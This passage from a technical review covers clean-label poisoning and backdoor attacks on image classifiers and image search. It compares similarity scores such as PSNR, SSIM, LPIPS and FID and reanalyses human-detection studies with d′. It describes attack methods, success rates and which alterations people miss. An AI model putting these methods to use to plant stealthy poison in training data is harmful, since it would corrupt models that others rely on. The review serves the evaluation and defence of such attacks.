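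In their main test, Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean pictures of the target class and trained the last layer of a network to separate two classes. Although the patch appeared in none of the training pictures, the poisoned model's accuracy on pictures with the patch was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 98.2%. The attack was weaker when they trained three layers instead of one.

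Both feature collision and hidden triggers aim at features that training may change. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, aimed at the training steps themselves. The gradient of the loss sets the direction of each step. An attacker who could put the victim image into the training set with a false label would get steps that lead to the desired mistake. Gradient matching produces similar steps from correctly labelled pictures. It alters them to minimise

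$$1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

where $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient that the victim would produce with the attacker's label, and $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the combined gradient of the altered pictures with their true labels. The expression is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Because the gradients cover the parameters of every layer, the poison also influences how the network learns its features.

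Gradient matching has a large advantage when a network trains from scratch. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 1% poison and a limit of 8/255, it succeeded in 45% of trials against an 18-layer network, while feature collision, label-consistent backdoors and hidden triggers all scored 0%. Geiping and colleagues also attacked networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. When they altered 0.05% of the photographs within the 8/255 limit, the networks misclassified the chosen image 80% of the time, though they usually tested only ten cases per setting.

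*SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning training data, treats feature collision, gradient matching and bullseye polytope as representative clean-label attacks. Bullseye polytope surrounds the victim with several poisons in feature space.

### Physical triggers and image search

Pasting a patch on an image requires access to the digital file. A physical trigger is an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, that somebody can wear or hold in front of a camera. Earlier physical-trigger attacks used mislabelled photographs of the object. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, instead altered correctly labelled photographs that did not show the object. They limited the alterations to 16/255 and altered 10% of the target class. They tried three methods, one matching features, one matching gradients and one matching the path of the model's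 parameters during training.

Gradient matching worked best overall. The table gives its attack success rates when all layers of a pre-trained network were trained further, next to those of mislabelled photographs that did show the object.

| Trigger and intended mistake | Altered photographs, correct labels | Photographs of the object, false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, one person taken for another | 99.1% | 99.5% |
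| Tennis ball, cat taken for a koala | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| Phone, cat taken for a red panda | 61.5% | 56.4% |

The altered photographs did about as well as real pictures of the object, although the attacker used neither false labels nor a visible trigger. Dao and colleagues think a few mislabelled photographs cannot cover all the ways a tennis ball can appear in a scene, while an optimised alteration can combine features from many such pictures. Feature matching did worse than the mislabelled photographs in both cat experiments, at 59.2% and 32.2%.

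The attack also depended on knowing the type of network being attacked. Poisoned images made using one type of network succeeded 81.5% of the time against that type and at most 0.4% of the time against three others. Those made using all four types succeeded at least 87% of the time against three of them and 37% of the time against the fourth.

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier paper from the same group (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), shows how much a network can learn from such alterations. The researchers altered photographs of one person to match those of a second person wearing a trigger object. They labelled the altered photographs as the second person, removed every real photograph of that person from the training set, and trained a network from scratch. The network recognised the second person in 75% of the removed photographs. The limit on alterations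 in this test was 32/255, twice the usual one. When the researchers magnified the alterations, the shapes of the trigger objects became visible.

The same technique works on image search. A deep hashing system converts each picture into a short code of, say, 64 values that are each −1 or 1. It answers a query with the pictures whose codes differ from the query's code in the fewest places. In *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to make one chosen, unaltered query picture return results from a category of the attacker's choice. They matched the size of the gradients as well as their direction. They counted an attack as successful if more than 30% of the top 40 results came from that category.

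The attackers trained their own copy of the system on a tenth of its data. With 100 poisons in CIFAR-10 (0.25%) and a limit of 16/255, they succeeded 38.6% of the time against one hashing method and 54.5% against another. With 65 poisons in a 100-class subset of ImageNet (0.05%) and a limit of 8/255, the success rates were 78.2% and 82.6%. Without an attack, no rate exceeded 1.9%. The quality of other searches changed by less than one percentage point, so the usual checks would not have revealed the attack.

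### Whether fainter alterations work less well

All these attacks need an alteration that a person overlooks and a model learns from. Geiping and colleagues note that without a limit on the alteration, the best single poison is a copy of the victim image. With the attacker's label on it, that copy would be ordinary mislabelled poison. The limit keeps the attack clean-label, but tightening it rules out some of the more effective poisons.

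Several experiments found the expected cost:

- Turner and colleagues found that larger alterations raised the attack success rate and also made the labels less plausible. When they reduced the trigger from full contrast to a change of 16 to 64 levels, 75 poisoned pictures of dogs were no longer enough, but 300 still were.
- In the 2024 face experiments, raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the success rate for one pair of people from 0% to 85%.
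- Geiping and colleagues used a limit of 32/255 against a commercial Google service whose network they did not know. The false class was among the model's top five answers in all five runs, but came first in only one.

In other experiments, the limit made little difference. Saha and colleagues tried limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and accuracy on pictures with the patch was 46.0%, 43.7% and 42.2%, respectively. Results varied far more between pairs of classes. Like the feature collision attack that needed only 2/255, this test trained just the last layer of the network. When the features are frozen, a faint alteration can bring a picture close to the victim, so a looser limit adds little.

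The number of poisons matters too. Dao and colleagues varied it together with the limit in their 2026 paper, using the tennis-ball trigger and training all layers. These are the attack success rates:

| Share of target class altered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 48/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 16.5% | 27.3% | 36.5% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% | 39.1% | 46.7% | 50.7% |
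| 10% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 64.6% | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 88.6% | 77.9% |
| 30% | 82.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 87.1% |

When few images were poisoned, stronger alterations helped a good deal, but an attacker could also make up for fainter alterations by poisoning more images. Altering 20% of the class by at most 4/255 worked slightly better than altering 10% by at most 16/255. An inspector would then have twice as many poisoned images to find, and the alteration in each would be fainter.

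With 30% of the class altered, success fell once the limit went above 16/255. Dao and colleagues suspect that the larger alterations were noisier and interfered with learning. Any alteration that fits within 16/255 also fits within 48/255, so the method must have failed to find the best alterations available under the looser limit.

Better optimisation can therefore make an attack both fainter and more effective. Dao and colleagues (2024) compared a strict limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value with a penalty that discouraged large changes and differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty raised the attack success rate from 51.9% to 97.8%. It also raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel, from 29.8 to 36.9. A picture scores about 30 when nearly every value has moved by the full 8 levels. The comparison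 is slightly uneven because the penalty lets some pixels exceed the limit, but the average change was clearly smaller. *Checkerboard* also aims for a more efficient alteration in attacks with few poisons, and derives its trigger pattern from a formula based on the statistics of natural images.

Picture size may matter as well. Li and colleagues argue that larger pictures offer more ways to match a gradient, so smaller changes are enough, which agrees with the weighted-sum arithmetic. Their altered ImageNet pictures scored nearly 37 decibels and their CIFAR-10 pictures about 30, but most of that gap arises because they limited changes on ImageNet to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10, and halving every change adds 6 decibels. The higher success rates on ImageNet, despite the tighter limit and a lower poison rate, are better evidence for their argument, although the two datasets differ in more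 than picture size.

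## What it means for a poisoned image to look clean

Papers on poisoning use "looks clean" for three different properties. People may be unable to tell a poisoned image from a particular original. The image may look natural, with nothing that suggests tampering. Or it may look like a member of a class, so that people would call it a scratch, for example. An image can have one of these properties without the others, and most reported scores measure only the match to an original.

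### Three hard cases

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) draws part of this distinction. The study, by a different group from the one behind PoiCGAN, re-created 20 published attacks on image classifiers. It called an alteration invisible if people could not see it when comparing the image with its original, and an image visually benign if it looked normal by itself.

A poisoned image can look clean on its own even when it looks different from its original. One attack uses a strong colour filter, Instagram's Nashville, as a backdoor trigger. The filter changes 99% of the pixel values, but people are used to seeing filtered photographs. When students saw the filtered picture next to its original, they noticed a difference 98.6% of the time. Without the original, they flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered pictures, and they also flagged 12% to 24% of clean pictures.

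A poisoned image can stay very close to its original and still look altered. Suppose an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of an airplane in a blue sky, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Real sky varies smoothly, so an inspector may notice the grain without having the original. Liu, Li and colleagues found such noise very noticeable on plain backgrounds like sky or a white wall, and harder to notice in pictures full of detail, an effect called masking.

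What counts as natural depends on the collection. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a method for testing whether people notice altered images, compare an image with the collection that its original came from and not with an ideal photograph. The ImageNet collection contains old, badly lit pictures, and an altered image with the same flaws fits in. By this standard, a crisp colour photograph would look out of place among greyscale pictures of steel. Their condition is

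$$|\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]| \le \Delta$$

where $R$ is a person's rating of how real an image looks, $x'$ is the altered image and $x$ comes from the original collection. They set $\Delta$ to 0.2 on a scale from −2 to 2. A separate condition covers class membership and requires that people would still give the altered image the same label.

A generated picture of a scratch has no original, because PoiCGAN's generator makes it from random noise and a label. Liu and colleagues still write that the attacker should minimise the visual difference from "the original sample", and they describe their pictures as similar to "their corresponding clean counterparts". The clean pictures they print are other members of the source and target classes. The comparison can show that the generated pictures resemble the source class, but not that anyone failed to notice an alteration.

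Class membership is often the easiest of the three properties to achieve. A blurry picture with obvious artefacts can still clearly show a scratch. Souri and colleagues' annotators judged only class membership.

Some attackers need their poisoned images to differ from an original. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, hide pieces of a copyrighted picture in an image generator's training data so that the generator later reproduces the whole picture. They want each poisoned image to score below 0.5 for similarity to the copyrighted picture, because a higher score would count as copying. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which picture the researchers compared the image with.

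### Pixel norms, mean squared error and PSNR

The usual scores compare an altered image $x'$ with its original $x$. Let $\delta_i = x'_i - x_i$ be the change in the $i$-th of $n$ pixel values. The simplest scores are norms, which measure the size of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \ne 0\}, \quad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

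The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changed values and $\ell_1$ adds up the changes. The other two are the norms that attackers usually limit. The mean squared error (MSE) and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) are the $\ell_2$ norm on other scales:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a closer match. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) gives 30 to 50 decibels (dB) as the typical range for satisfactory quality.

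Two very different edits to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can both fall at the bottom of that range. One edit changes every value by 8 levels, which gives an MSE of 64. The other turns a black patch of 7 by 7 pixels white. The patch covers 1/1,024 of the picture and each of its values changes by 255, so the MSE is $255^2/1024$, or about 63.5.

| | Every value changed by 8 | 7×7 patch turned from black to white |
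|---|---|---|
| Share of values changed | 100% | 0.1% |
| Average change | 8 levels | 0.25 levels |
| Largest change | 8 levels | 255 levels |
| MSE | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |

Anyone could point to a white square in a black area. The other edit changes every value by 8, and how it looks depends on the direction of the changes. If every value rises, the picture becomes slightly brighter, and few people would notice without the original. If half the values rise and half fall at random, the picture becomes grainy. The PSNR is the same in both cases because it is calculated from the average squared change, which doesn't depend on the direction or position of the changes.

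The same arithmetic gives a minimum PSNR for any attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. If no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$ levels, the PSNR is at least $20\log_{10}(255/\varepsilon)$, which is 30.1 dB for a limit of 8 and 24.0 dB for a limit of 16. A reported PSNR of 31 dB therefore adds very little information if the paper already states a limit of 8. One noise attack with a limit of 8 averaged 30.4 dB in the tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, probably because values close to black or white could not always change by the full 8 levels.

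PSNR can also differ from viewers' judgments when the distortions are ordinary. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) compare two damaged versions of one photograph, one heavily compressed as a JPEG and the other with added colour noise. Their PSNRs are almost equal (21.6 and 21.3 dB), but viewers rated the compressed picture 1.66 and the noisy one 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 9. People see fine detail less sharply in colour than in brightness, so an attacker can make large colour changes that viewers overlook. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a method that alters photographs to stop people from turning them into fake videos, uses this argument to explain its low PSNR and SSIM scores.

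PSNR can also be far too low for a change that viewers can't see. A picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, looks the same to a viewer after the stripes move sideways by one pixel. But every value changes by 255, so the PSNR drops to 0 dB, the lowest possible score.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004 to get closer to human vision. It compares the two pictures in small windows:

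$$\text{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by zero. The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the others compare contrast and structure. The final score, averaged over all windows, is 1 for identical pictures and can fall as low as −1.

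SSIM partly accounts for masking. Suppose again that every value rises or falls by 8 at random. In a flat window, the original variance is 0 and the noise adds a variance of 64, so the score is about $58.5/(64+58.5)$, or 0.48. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 40 levels, the same noise gives a score of about 0.98. If all the values in a mid-grey window rise by 8 together, the score is above 0.99. The PSNR is 30.1 dB in all three cases.

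But SSIM is also an average, so damage in one small place may barely lower it. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, the white square from the earlier example falls inside fewer than 1% of the windows. All the others score 1, so the average stays above 0.98. The obvious square therefore scores much better than faint grain on a flat background. SSIM also fails on the shifted stripes, which score close to −1.

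A third common score, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), compares the features that a neural network computes from the two pictures. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p} \|w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{p} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{p})\|_2^2$$

For each layer $l$, the formula compares the two pictures' features $\hat{y}$, scaled to the same length, at each of $N_l$ positions $p$ and adds up the squared differences. The weights $w_l$ determine how much each feature counts. Identical pictures score 0.

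Zhang and colleagues set the weights using human judgements. They showed people a small piece of a picture with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. One person's choice matched another's 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The $\ell_2$ norm and SSIM each matched people's choices about 63% of the time, and three standard networks did so 67% to 69% of the time before the researchers adjusted any weights. The researchers also point out that blurring changes pixel values only a little but people see it as a large change, and that network features are more sensitive to blurring than SSIM is.

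LPIPS has weaknesses that matter for poisoned images:

- Poisons often involve very small changes. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that at this level LPIPS captured masking less well than older, hand-built models of human vision.
- The size of the picture affects the score. When Saini and colleagues enlarged a set of test pictures from 256 to 512 pixels on the short side, the correlation between LPIPS and human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.66.
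- Scores based on network features can be too generous to pictures that look plausible but have the wrong geometry, according to *A unified Benchmark for Multi-Frame Image Restoration under Severe Refractive Warping* (2026).
- An attacker can optimise an image to get a good score. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) gives this as one reason for reporting nine scores instead of one.

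The choice of score can also decide which attack appears closest to the original. These are averages that Liu, Li and colleagues measured for four kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 8 levels | 30.4 dB | 0.928 | 0.011 |
| Small black-and-white square | 25.2 dB | 0.953 | 0.034 |
| Blended-in picture of Hello Kitty | 19.8 dB | 0.898 | 0.007 |
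| Instagram filter | 12.6 dB | 0.722 | 0.083 |

The noise does best on PSNR, the square on SSIM and Hello Kitty on LPIPS. A researcher who reported only one score could present any of these three as the closest match.

Recent tests suggest that these scores match human ratings fairly well for ordinary distortions and less well for the output of image generators. Saini and colleagues measured the match by rank correlation, where 1 means that the score and the people put the pictures in the same order. Across four collections of pictures distorted by blur, compression and the like, the average correlation was 0.76 for PSNR, 0.75 for SSIM, 0.80 for LPIPS and 0.93 for their own score, JLD. On a fifth collection, which contains the output of GANs and image-restoration programs, the correlation fell to 0.26 for PSNR, 0.36 for SSIM, about 0.61 for LPIPS and about 0.62 for JLD. The scores may be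 even less reliable for images made to fool a classifier. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 scores on such images, and even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

### Images without an original

None of these scores can be applied to an image generated from noise, because there is no $x$ to subtract. Comparing the image with a genuine photograph of the same class doesn't help, because two genuine pictures of different scratches do not line up, so their pixels differ almost everywhere. If the two pictures are unrelated and each has the same average brightness and a standard deviation of 40 levels, the MSE between them is about $40^2 + 40^2 = 3{,}200$ and the PSNR is 13.1 dB. A blank grey card of the same average brightness would score better against either picture, with an MSE of 1,600 and a PSNR of 16.1 dB, even though it shows no scratch.

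Researchers instead compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. The most common score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of 2,048 features. If the real images have mean features $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated ones have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

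$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower value means the sets are more alike. The first term compares their average features, and the second compares how the features vary, individually and together. With only one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$.

A few odd images hardly affect these averages. Suppose that a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among real images. An attacker generates 1,000 images, of which 990 match this distribution and ten have a value of 4. If the feature follows a bell curve, only about one real image in 30,000 would exceed 4. The ten odd images raise the mean to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 1.07, which gives a distance of about 0.007. If every image were instead shifted by 0.1, too little to notice, the distance would be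 0.010, which is worse. Yet an inspector might become suspicious after seeing just one of the ten odd images.

Fazlija and colleagues found that this kind of distance, computed with features from a newer network, conflicted sharply with human judgement. They tested six attacks that alter photographs from ImageNet. People gave the lowest ratings to an attack that recolours parts of the photograph. Its ratings averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03 for the real pictures shown alongside. Yet this attack had the best Fréchet distance of the six, at 147, while the attack that people rated highest had the worst, at 1,865.

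The number of images may explain much of this. The distance was calculated only on pictures that fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for the recolouring attack and 240 for the attack people rated highest. With one exception, attacks with larger sets had better distances. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* warns that FID is sensitive to sample size when sets are small. The steel pictures would have the same problem, since 300 per class are far too few to estimate how 2,048 features vary together.

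Some authors draw conclusions from FID that it can't support. FID doesn't compare any image with its own original, yet *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, lists it among measures of whether people can detect an alteration. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) poison an image generator so that chosen features appear together more or less often in its output. FID is similar before and after the attack, which makes a general drop in quality less likely but can't rule out visible flaws in individual images. They nevertheless take it as a sign of "no perceptible loss in output quality". They also note that there is no standard way to measure the stealth of a poisoning attack.

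Nearest-neighbour comparison keeps more information about individual images. In one version, each real image has a neighbourhood in feature space that extends to its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these neighbourhoods. Recall reverses the roles to measure how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones cover. A generator that keeps producing the same convincing scratch would have high precision and low recall.

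Precision can be too lenient as well. In the tests by Fazlija and colleagues, the recolouring attack that people rated lowest had a precision of 0.999, evidently because its strangely coloured pictures lay close to real ones in the feature space. Precision relies on distances to nearest neighbours, as did the outlier filters that failed against pGAN.

An inspector can sort the images by their distance from the nearest real one and look at both ends of the list. The most distant images are the most likely to look odd, and the closest may be near-copies of real photographs. These distances depend on which real images the inspector uses. A good PoiCGAN image labelled "pitted surface" should be close to real images of scratches but may be far from real images of pitting.

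## What people detect from the image alone

Similarity scores at best predict what people will notice. Researchers can test this directly by showing people both clean and altered images and counting how many of each they flag. Few papers that propose an attack include such a test, so Liu, Li and colleagues ran a large one for *Hide and Seek*, using the 20 published attacks they had re-created.

Ten of the study's 20 attacks are backdoor attacks. The others are evasion attacks, which alter a picture to fool a trained model and don't change the training data. The study's averages combine both kinds. All 20 attacks alter an existing picture, so the results don't cover images that a generator makes from noise, as PoiCGAN's does.

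### Three ways of inspecting an image

Over six weeks, senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements. The pictures came from six collections, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs, and the students saw no labels.

One group of students saw 20 pairs of pictures and said whether the two pictures in each pair looked identical. A tenth of the pairs were identical, and the rest showed an original beside its altered version. Somebody who owns the original dataset could check suspect pictures in the same way. A second group saw three clean pictures from one collection, then judged 20 more from that collection as benign or suspicious. A third group judged 20 pictures without any references, like somebody who has downloaded unfamiliar data.

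| | Original alongside | Three clean samples | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 504 | 512 | 510 |
| Altered images flagged (detection rate) | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean images flagged (false alarm rate) | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |

Half of the students finished the 20 pairs within 91 seconds, and half of those with clean samples finished their 20 pictures within 66 seconds, or about three seconds per picture.

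The students without references, whom Liu, Li and colleagues had expected to do worst, caught more altered pictures than the students with clean samples. The researchers concluded that their results refute the common claim that people who don't know the dataset easily miss altered images. But the students without references also flagged almost twice as many clean pictures.

### Sensitivity and readiness to flag

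A detection rate can't show by itself how well people tell poisoned images from clean ones, since somebody who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to flag. It assumes that every image looks suspicious to some degree, and that the inspector flags those above a personal threshold. Among clean images, the degree of suspicion follows a bell curve. Among poisoned ones it follows a curve of the same width, but centred higher if the inspector can see any difference. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

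$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. The function $z(p)$ gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. An inspector who flags clean and poisoned images equally often has a d′ of 0, however many that is. The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

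A positive criterion means that the inspector is reluctant to flag, and a negative one that the inspector flags readily.

For the students with clean samples, $z(0.622)$ is 0.31 and $z(0.1246)$ is −1.15, so d′ is about 1.5. The same calculation gives the other values:

| | Original alongside | Three clean samples | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Criterion | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

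The students without references were worse at telling altered pictures from clean ones. They caught more of the altered pictures because they had a lower threshold for flagging any picture. If the students with clean samples had also flagged 23.7% of the clean pictures, the model predicts that they would have caught about 77% of the altered ones instead of 62%.

In the running example of 100 poisoned images among 1,000, inspectors with clean samples would flag about 62 poisoned images and 112 clean ones. Without the samples, they would flag about 68 poisoned and 213 clean, which is 107 more flags for six more poisoned images. Picking 107 images at random from those that the inspectors with samples had passed would have caught about five. So the claim that Liu, Li and colleagues reject is partly right. People who don't know a dataset are worse at telling its clean images from altered ones,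 although they may still catch more of the altered ones because they flag more images overall.

These d′ values are approximate because they come from rates averaged over 23 versions of the attacks, six collections and hundreds of students with different thresholds, and a d′ calculated from averaged rates is not the average of the individual d′ values. The 2.3 is only loosely comparable with the other two because comparing two pictures is a different task from judging one and strictly needs a different formula.

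The false alarm rate also varied widely between collections. On ImageNet it stayed below 5.5% in all three conditions, so people recognised ordinary photographs as clean with or without references. Having three clean examples helped most when even untampered images looked strange. MNIST-M, for instance, places handwritten digits over pieces of colour photographs, and students flagged 30.3% of its clean pictures when they had examples and 48.8% when they had none.

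### Which alterations people notice

Most of the attacks were easy to see next to the original image. Students noticed 17 of the 23 versions more than 70% of the time, and 11 of them more than 85%.

Patches pasted onto part of the picture were the most obvious, and they looked wrong even without a reference. Students caught 92.7% of them when shown the original alongside and 89.0% when shown clean samples. One patch, a square of colours computed to activate particular parts of the network, had a detection rate of about 99% in every condition.

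Faint noise over the whole picture was harder to notice. In evasion attacks, students noticed it 62.0% of the time next to the original and 49.4% of the time with clean samples. Backdoor attacks that use noise were easier to spot, at 70% to 80%, because attackers make the noise stronger so that the model learns a firm rule from it. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the common limit of 8 levels per pixel value already allows noticeable noise.

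People in the study also easily detected clean-label poison, with or without references. The study tested two such attacks, the hidden triggers of Saha and colleagues and a faint brightness ramp across the picture. The hidden-trigger pictures had an average PSNR of only 27.4 dB. The study did not include feature collision or gradient matching, some versions of which limit changes to the picture much more tightly, so the finding doesn't extend to all clean-label poison.

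The reference mattered most for detecting changes that transform the whole picture. Students noticed these changes 72.9% of the time when the original was beside the altered image, about half the time when they had clean samples, and 53.7% of the time when they had no references. The difference was largest for the Instagram colour filter, which looks normal until the original is beside it. Its d′, calculated with the average false alarm rates, fell from about 3.8 next to the original to less than 0.9 in the other two conditions.

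The hardest backdoor to see was WaNet, which bends the picture slightly. Students detected it 28.5% of the time when they saw the original next to it, 17.8% when they had clean samples for reference, and 32.6% when they had no references. The rate almost doubled from clean samples to no references, but d′ stayed between 0.2 and 0.3, so the students were flagging more images of every kind rather than getting better at seeing the bends.

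Whether people noticed a change also depended on the picture, both with noise and with other attacks. Small patches were harder to find in large photographs, and most attacks of every kind stood out on computer-drawn digits with plain backgrounds.

Liu, Li and colleagues then checked whether the usual similarity scores predict what people notice. They ranked the attacks by score and by detection rate, and calculated the rank correlation between the two:

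| Score | Original alongside | Three clean samples | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The signs differ because only LPIPS rises as the match gets worse. All three scores correlated strongly with detection when people could see the original, and much less when they could not. This makes sense, because the scores measure how far an image is from an original that the inspector cannot see. Noise attacks were an exception. For these, PSNR had a correlation with detection of −0.80 when people had clean samples and −0.75 when they had none, and LPIPS did about as well. People can recognize noise without seeing the original, and both scores mostly measure how much noise there is. The correlations were weak for patches and whole-picture changes.

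### The original test of WaNet

Nguyen and Tran (2021) had tested their method, *WaNet*, on people themselves. They argue that people are quick to spot something that doesn't belong in a picture, but poor at noticing small changes of shape. Their trigger therefore shifts the existing pixels slightly instead of adding anything, as if the picture were printed on rubber and pulled gently at several points.

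They chose 25 pictures of German traffic signs, made a warped copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, after learning how the attack works and what traces it leaves. Nguyen and Tran repeated this with four older attacks, which gave 2,000 answers per attack. They report the share of wrong answers, which converts into detection and false alarm rates:

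| Trigger | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Blended-in picture | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Faint stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Fake reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

Warping was clearly the hardest to detect, and people who were looking for it also became less sure about clean pictures. They still gave the right answer 72% of the time and flagged warped pictures three and a half times as often as clean ones, whereas someone guessing at random would flag both equally often. These results don't support Nguyen and Tran's conclusion that humans can't detect the images. Nguyen and Tran base it on the 38.6% of warped pictures that people missed, which they call "not far away" from the 50% of random selection.

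Nguyen and Tran's participants also did far better than the students in *Hide and Seek*, who noticed only 28.5% of warped pictures even with the original next to them. Training is a likely reason, since Nguyen and Tran's participants knew to look for bends. Bends are also easier to spot in a traffic sign than in a frog, because everybody knows what shape the sign should be. The two warped signs that people caught most often had a circle that was not quite round and an edge that curved slightly. Each warped sign was also in the same set as its original, so an attentive participant could compare them. No experiment has separated these explanations.

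### What it takes to show that people are guessing

Some authors claim that people looking for an attack's poison do no better than chance, which is the strongest claim possible about its concealment. The chance level depends on the task. If people judge images one at a time, they perform at chance when they flag poisoned and clean images at the same rate, whether that rate is 5% or 50%. If they pick the one poisoned image from a group of five, they perform at chance when they are right 20% of the time. An advantage of the second format is that a person's general readiness to flag images cannot affect the result.

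*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (February 2026) presents InvLBA, an attack that plants a trigger in a diffusion model's internal representation of a picture partway through generation, so that the remaining steps smooth over the traces. The paper says its human test follows WaNet's protocol, but WaNet's participants judged pictures one at a time. In the InvLBA test, 20 people who had heard about typical backdoor triggers saw groups of one poisoned and four clean pictures, with 200 groups from each of three collections. They picked the wrong picture 80.2% of the time on average, which the paper calls "statistically indistinguishable" from guessing, where the expected rate is 80%.

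The paper gives neither a margin of error nor a statistical test, but a reader can estimate the margin. If people are right in a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

to either side of $p$. If all 20 people judged all 200 groups, there were 4,000 answers per collection, a number that fits the reported percentages. The margin is then about 1.2 percentage points:

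| Collection | Correct picks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 19.2% | 18.0–20.4% |
| ImageNet pictures | 19.6% | 18.3–20.8% |
| Cars | 20.6% | 19.3–21.8% |

All three intervals are narrow and include 20%. Even the top of the interval for cars, 21.8%, corresponds to a d′ of less than 0.1. People with a d′ of 1.2, as in the WaNet test, would have picked the right picture about 56% of the time.

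A small test can also produce an interval that includes the chance level simply because the interval is wide. Suppose one person judges 25 poisoned and 25 clean pictures and gets 28 of the 50 right, which is 56%, with an interval from 42% to 70%. The person could be guessing, or could have a d′ of about 1, which would make the attack only a little harder to see than WaNet. Failing to find a difference in such a test is therefore not evidence that people can't tell the pictures apart.

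The formula also assumes that all answers are independent, but answers from the same person or about the same picture are not, so the true intervals for InvLBA are somewhat wider. Adding participants to the WaNet test would have made the result more precise for those 25 traffic signs but revealed little about other pictures.

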